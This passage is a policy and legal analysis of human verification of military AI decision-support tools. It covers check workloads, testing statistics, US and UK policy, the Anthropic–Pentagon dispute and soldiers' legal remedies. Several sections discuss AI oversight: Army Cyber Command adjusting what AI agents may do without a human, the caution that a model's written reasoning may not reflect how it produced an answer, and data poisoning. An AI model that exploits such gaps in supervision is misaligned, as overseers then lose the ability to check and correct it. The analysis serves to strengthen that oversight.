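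| Operator, who verifies an answer | The source behind the answer, and a second source independent of it | Minutes for each answer | To reject the answer without a penalty |
| Commander, who decides | What the staff checked, what they did not, and what waiting would cost | Enough to ask a question and hear the reply | To delay or cancel |
| Investigator, who records failures | What the system showed and what people did | Weeks, while logs and memories last | To see secret records and question senior officers |

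It is easy to underestimate how long curating takes. By August 2026 the US Army had identified more than 1,600 databases for VICTOR, its lessons-learned chatbot, and a curator who spent one day on each would need about seven years. The Army could start with records in which an error can kill, such as bridge limits and jammer settings, and have the software mark everything else as unreviewed. The curator also needs to know the subject, because a clerk could spot an old radar manual but not the wrong frequencies in it.

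Testers face a similar shortage of time. Suppose an expert can grade 50 of a chatbot's answers a day, or 1,000 in 20 working days. Even if all 1,000 are right, the expert can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. That may be good enough for questions about spare parts but not about minefields. The tester then has to turn the results into a limit on use, such as "vehicles in open ground, not in forest". The limit will work better if the software enforces it, because a tired analyst may forget what the manual says.

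The number of operators a headquarters needs is

outputs per hour × minutes per check / 60

If a tool makes 40 recommendations an hour and each takes six minutes to check, four people are needed to check them all. One person working alone would have 90 seconds for each. The headquarters can slow the tool down, find more people or check only a sample, but it should not record unchecked recommendations as reviewed. Critics raised this kind of mismatch at a hearing in Washington in September, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

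A commander can't repeat all this work and mostly needs to know what it covered. "The load limit dates from 2024, and a drone saw the bridge standing yesterday" is more useful than "bridge verified". Commanders also need the authority to delay, which a captain may lack if the brigade has fixed the crossing for 05:00. Before the strike on the school in Minab, senior commanders had that authority but reportedly bypassed a warning about old intelligence. If the software had required a named officer to record a reason for overriding the warning, doing so would have taken about a minute and given investigators a starting point.

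Investigators need a log of the model's version, the records it used, what appeared on the screen and what the user did. It has to cover rejected advice as well as accepted advice. Suppose tests show that 5 percent of a tool's recommendations are wrong, or about 50 in every 1,000. If the staff accepted 998 of 1,000, about 48 wrong ones got through even if both rejections were correct. An investigator can then tell, before anyone is hurt, that the checking was mostly a formality. Near misses can also give early warning. No one investigates when a driver notices an empty market and turns back, but the next convoy may follow the same map down the same road.

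### How far Directive 3000.09 reaches

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the previous version never required a human in the loop. "Appropriate" also has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In 2016 US diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation.

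The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to a lessons-learned chatbot, a map of ambush risk or a planning assistant. Targeting software is harder to classify. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those whose software identifies possible targets and presents them to an operator, so the Patriot computer that mistook a British jet for a missile in 2003 would come under the current rules. Those rules do not seem to cover a separate program that suggests the same target to a staff, who pass it to a pilot, although its mistake could kill the same people. Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action belong.

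Weapons that do come under the directive need realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and screens that give operators clear feedback on the system's status. Officials must also watch for changes in design or surroundings that require new tests. Such a rule would presumably have required a new test of Project Maven's recognition models when they were moved from desert to jungle, before analysts relied on them. However, the directive does not guarantee compliance. It probably covered the combat system on USS Gettysburg, whose crew did not know that their identification equipment had failed when they shot down a US jet.

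The Pentagon's five ethical principles, adopted in 2020 and repeated in the directive, apply to all its AI, including decision support. One requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses for as long as it is in service. That is hard to apply to a chatbot that will answer almost any question a soldier types. The principles also set no minimum score for a decision aid and name no official who must approve one.

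In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. His memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and requires annual reviews after that, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide.

### The AI-first directive and Congress

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy directing the department to become an "AI-first" force. It calls for users to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release and for officials to remove slow approvals. It also accepts some risk from models that do not do quite what their users intend, on the grounds that moving too slowly is riskier.

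There is a good safety argument for part of this. Newer models are usually more accurate, so a soldier who has to use a two-year-old chatbot gets mistakes that a newer one would avoid. But 30 days contains only about 20 working days, which is enough time for the expert above to grade 1,000 answers, and the grading would have to start again with the next release. The schedule is more realistic for a tester who already has a bank of secret questions that software can mark.

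In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress orders the Pentagon to set up a team that will write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The framework covers AI the department develops or buys, so it should apply to decision aids as well as weapons. Another section of the act requires a security policy that deals with data poisoning.

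The following year's bill could go further. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft relies on the Pentagon's test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, and that the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House Armed Services Committee's draft included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. By 5 December, neither set of provisions had become law.

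These debates have also begun to address decision support explicitly. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the proposed rules would require some governance of the tools used for strike planning in Iran. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would require a designated human with a practical ability to override the system for decisions including "lethal targeting support", according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require records of target selection for review after an attack, the news site MeriTalk reports. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the Senate's efforts but see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

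These human-control rules mostly concern force against an enemy. A wrong jammer setting or a bad route can kill a soldier without anyone selecting a target, so the rules might not cover a tool that advises on jammer settings or routes, even if all the bills passed.

British policy is broader, because the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI (JSP 936) covers AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice. It requires the main branches of defence to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and it requires projects to assess their risks throughout a system's life. However, there is little public evidence of how often those officers have delayed or stopped a tool.

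### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict applies whether or not a tool counts as a weapon. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

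A commander can't meet this duty by pointing to a score of 0.95. Whether relying on it was reasonable depends on what the commander knew about the tool and what other checks were available. AI can also make the duty more demanding. If software can compare 1,000 target entries with recent satellite images in a few minutes, a staff can no longer argue that checking them all would have taken too long.

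In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these laws, accepts that decision-support systems can help commanders, for example by bringing together information about civilians. But it wants the systems to support human judgement, not replace it, and users to be able to question the output and compare it with other sources. It also argues that forces may need to slow down at some points to make lawful decisions. These are recommendations, whereas Article 57 binds the states that have joined the protocol.

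Article 57 protects civilians and does not require commanders to verify that a route is safe for their own troops. For that, troops have to depend on military regulations, good leadership and, in some countries, the courts.

### Proposals aimed at decision support

CSET proposes that commanders decide when, where and for what purposes their staff may use the tool, and change its settings as conditions change. Operators would train on the tool's limits, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam. Units would renew their certification regularly, and each would have a responsible AI officer who records flaws and mistakes, much as military safety officers record accidents.

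Most of CSET's package builds on existing military practice, such as training soldiers before they drive tanks. The incident records would probably help most, because every other unit with the same tool could learn from one unit's near miss. The weak point is the responsible AI officer, who may have to report mistakes made by the superior who writes that officer's evaluation. Sending reports to an office outside the unit would help. The Pentagon does not appear to have made the package mandatory.

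*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes extending Directive 3000.09 to cover decision support. This software chooses which targets and options a human sees before the human decides. The memo argues that officials have neglected it because they assume that leaving the final decision to a human preserves human judgement. Under the proposal, a named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI suggested the target. Operators would review every AI-generated target at each stage, systems would keep readable logs, and lawyers would review the software as they review a new weapon.

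By a rough estimate, reviewing every target is manageable. US forces hit about 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 340 a day. If AI had suggested every one and each needed an hour of review in total, 29 people on 12-hour shifts could have done the work. At three hours each, it would have taken 86. Reviewing the suggested targets that commanders rejected would take more people, as would peaks such as the first day, but the number would still be small for a campaign of that size.

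Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that systems preserve the model's written reasoning, but this record can mislead because a language model can write a plausible justification that did not produce its answer. A log of the documents the model retrieved and the choices it displayed is better evidence. Naming one accountable person is also risky, because if that person has 90 seconds per target, the rule mainly determines in advance who takes the blame.

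### When checking costs lives

The military's strongest objection to more checks is that delay also kills soldiers. A wounded soldier, for example, may bleed to death while waiting for a second opinion. Hegseth applies the same reasoning to whole programmes in his strategy, because a useful tool helps nobody during a year spent in review. ARI, an American policy group that wants urgent attention to the risks, accepts in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that there is a serious case for military AI, since it can process information at a scale and speed no human team can match.

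A check is worth the wait if

e × c × L > D

where e is the chance that the advice is wrong, c the share of errors the check catches, L the expected casualties from acting on wrong advice, and D the expected casualties from the delay. Suppose a route recommendation has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, an hour's check would catch 75 percent of the errors, and a wrong route would cost eight casualties. The check prevents 0.02 × 0.75 × 8 = 0.12 casualties on average. If waiting an hour costs 0.05, the convoy should wait. If a company under attack is running out of ammunition and the delay would cost it 0.5, the convoy should go.

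Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the comparison shows why one rule for all advice would be a mistake. Warnings to aircraft are urgent, and a false one usually causes only a detour, so it makes sense to send them at once and check a sample later. But when a fixed building has been on a target list for years, staff could have checked the entry in the months before the attack, even if surprise matters on the day.

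Army Cyber Command, which defends the US Army's networks and conducts operations in cyberspace, keeps adjusting its oversight of AI agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the process at a conference in October, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). Staff watch the agents at work and decide, daily and weekly, what the agents may do alone and what needs a human in the loop. Eubank said that for now a human in the loop safeguards the work.

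Revisiting the level of supervision is more sensible than fixing it once, and headquarters work gives staff many chances to see mistakes. But staff can't judge how often rare errors occur from a few good weeks. The command would need to decide in advance which results would make it take a task back from an agent. Otherwise busy staff will find it easier to loosen supervision than to tighten it. Eubank's published remarks do not include error rates or the threshold for letting an agent work alone.

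### Limits set by the supplier

Companies can also restrict how armed forces use their models. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets alone, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials argued that the law and military policy should set the limits, not a private company that might hold up an operation.

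After the two sides failed to agree in February 2026, the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, its term for a company or product that could threaten the security of sensitive data. Martin reports that the label was still in place in May, although Trump had said the company was "shaping up". Two court cases between Anthropic and the Pentagon were under way in June, according to MeriTalk. That month's presidential memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with any AI firm that wants to limit how the government uses its products, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains. Small Wars Journal adds that contracts must also stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval.

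The rule against disabling systems protects soldiers who rely on a tool, since a planning assistant that stops working during a battle is dangerous whoever switched it off. The case for removing every limit on use is weaker. A supplier often knows a model's faults better than its customer does, and its refusal to sell the model for a task can be useful evidence that the model isn't ready. But a company can't see the operation, and voters can't remove its directors.

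The dispute had little to do with the accuracy of the advice. Neither of Anthropic's two limits stopped officers from using Claude through Maven to help plan strikes that people then approved. Even when a contract forbids some uses, the armed forces still have to check the AI's answers in the uses it allows.

### What an American soldier can claim

An American soldier hurt by the military's negligence usually cannot sue the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for negligence by federal employees, but in *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court excluded injuries to service members that arise from activity "incident to service". One claim came from the widow of Lieutenant Rudolph Feres, who died in a barracks fire that she blamed on an unsafe heating plant. If a planning tool sent a truck over a weak bridge because the Army had neglected the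 tool's database, the same rule would almost certainly stop the driver's family from suing.

The Court reasoned partly that soldiers already receive benefits without having to prove fault. Today a family gets a $100,000 death gratuity, and often insurance and monthly payments. Later courts have added that lawsuits would draw judges into questions of military discipline. Critics, including Justice Clarence Thomas, have urged the Supreme Court to reconsider *Feres*. Since 2019 Congress has allowed claims for malpractice in military hospitals, paid through the Pentagon instead of the courts. It excluded treatment in a combat zone, so a medic's choice there of whom to put on a helicopter would not qualify.

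The family may still be able to sue the company that made the tool, but only under certain conditions, as Wright (2026) stresses in *When You Are Injured on Active Duty*, a guide for reservists. The most important conditions come from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after a crash. His father argued that he could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

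These conditions fit a hatch much better than a language model. The government can approve a drawing of a hatch, but nobody at the Pentagon specifies the billions of weights in a commercial model, so a supplier might fail the first condition. The second could favour the supplier, because if a contract requires 95 percent of answers to be right, one wrong answer, even a fatal one, does not show that the product broke the contract. The third would depend on what the company knew from its own tests, and on whether a general notice that the model can make mistakes counts as a warning.

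A family would also have to prove what caused the death. A supplier might say, as Palantir did after the Minab strike, that it is not responsible for the underlying data. If the court agreed that the government's records were at fault, *Feres* would protect the government, and the family could lose against both the supplier and the government.

In April 2026, the Supreme Court made some of these cases easier to bring. Winston Hencely, a soldier, was wounded in 2016 when an employee of the contractor Fluor carried out a suicide bombing on a US base in Afghanistan. He alleged that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as the military required. The Court ruled 6–3 that *Boyle* does not protect a contractor that violates the government's instructions, even in a war zone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating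 in a Combat* (2026). The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Fluor had been negligent.

For software, the ruling makes the contract's wording very important. If a contract requires a tool to flag records more than a year old and the tool doesn't, a soldier's claim might go ahead, but if the Army approved a version without that feature, *Boyle* might still block the claim. The three dissenting judges warned that such lawsuits could expose sensitive documents and force courts to examine the military's own decisions. Both problems would be acute in a case about secret target data. Contractors will probably reconsider their risks and prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Congress could still pass a law changing the rule.

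No court appears to have ruled on a soldier's claim over advice from a machine-learning system, and the closest precedents are older. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected claims over an Iranian airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, including claims against makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft* (1993), a federal trial court dismissed claims by families of Marines killed by an American missile in the Gulf War. Both courts relied partly on the rule that protects the government from claims over combat. After *Hencely*, those decisions are a less certain guide to cases in which a company broke its contract.

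### What a British soldier can claim

British soldiers have been able to sue the Ministry of Defence for negligence since 1987, when Parliament lifted a bar on such claims. The ministry can still rely on combat immunity, which protects decisions made during fighting. The leading case on the limits of that immunity, *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), arose partly from an incident outside Basra in March 2003, when one British tank fired on another. Those claimants argued that the ministry should have provided better identification equipment and training before the battle. Other families sued over soldiers killed by roadside bombs in lightly armoured Land Rovers.

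The Supreme Court allowed the claims to go to trial. By four votes to three, it held that combat immunity should be narrow and does not automatically cover decisions about equipment and training made far from the fighting. It also held unanimously that British soldiers abroad keep the protection of the European Convention on Human Rights, including the right to life. But the judges did not find the ministry negligent, and they warned courts not to impose unrealistic duties on people who plan and conduct military operations. The dissenters feared that officials would make military decisions with future lawsuits in mind.

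By the same reasoning, a family might challenge a decision to buy a recognition model without testing it in snow, or to issue a chatbot without teaching soldiers its limits. They would have little chance of succeeding against a lieutenant who followed the chatbot's advice under fire. A headquarters that failed to update a map during a campaign would fall somewhere in between. This too is untested, since no British judgment appears to apply *Smith* to AI advice.

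A 2021 law also sets a six-year limit on most injury and death claims from overseas operations, counted from the event or from when the claimant learned the key facts. A family might learn of the software's role only years later, and could then prove what the soldier saw on screen only if the ministry had kept the log.
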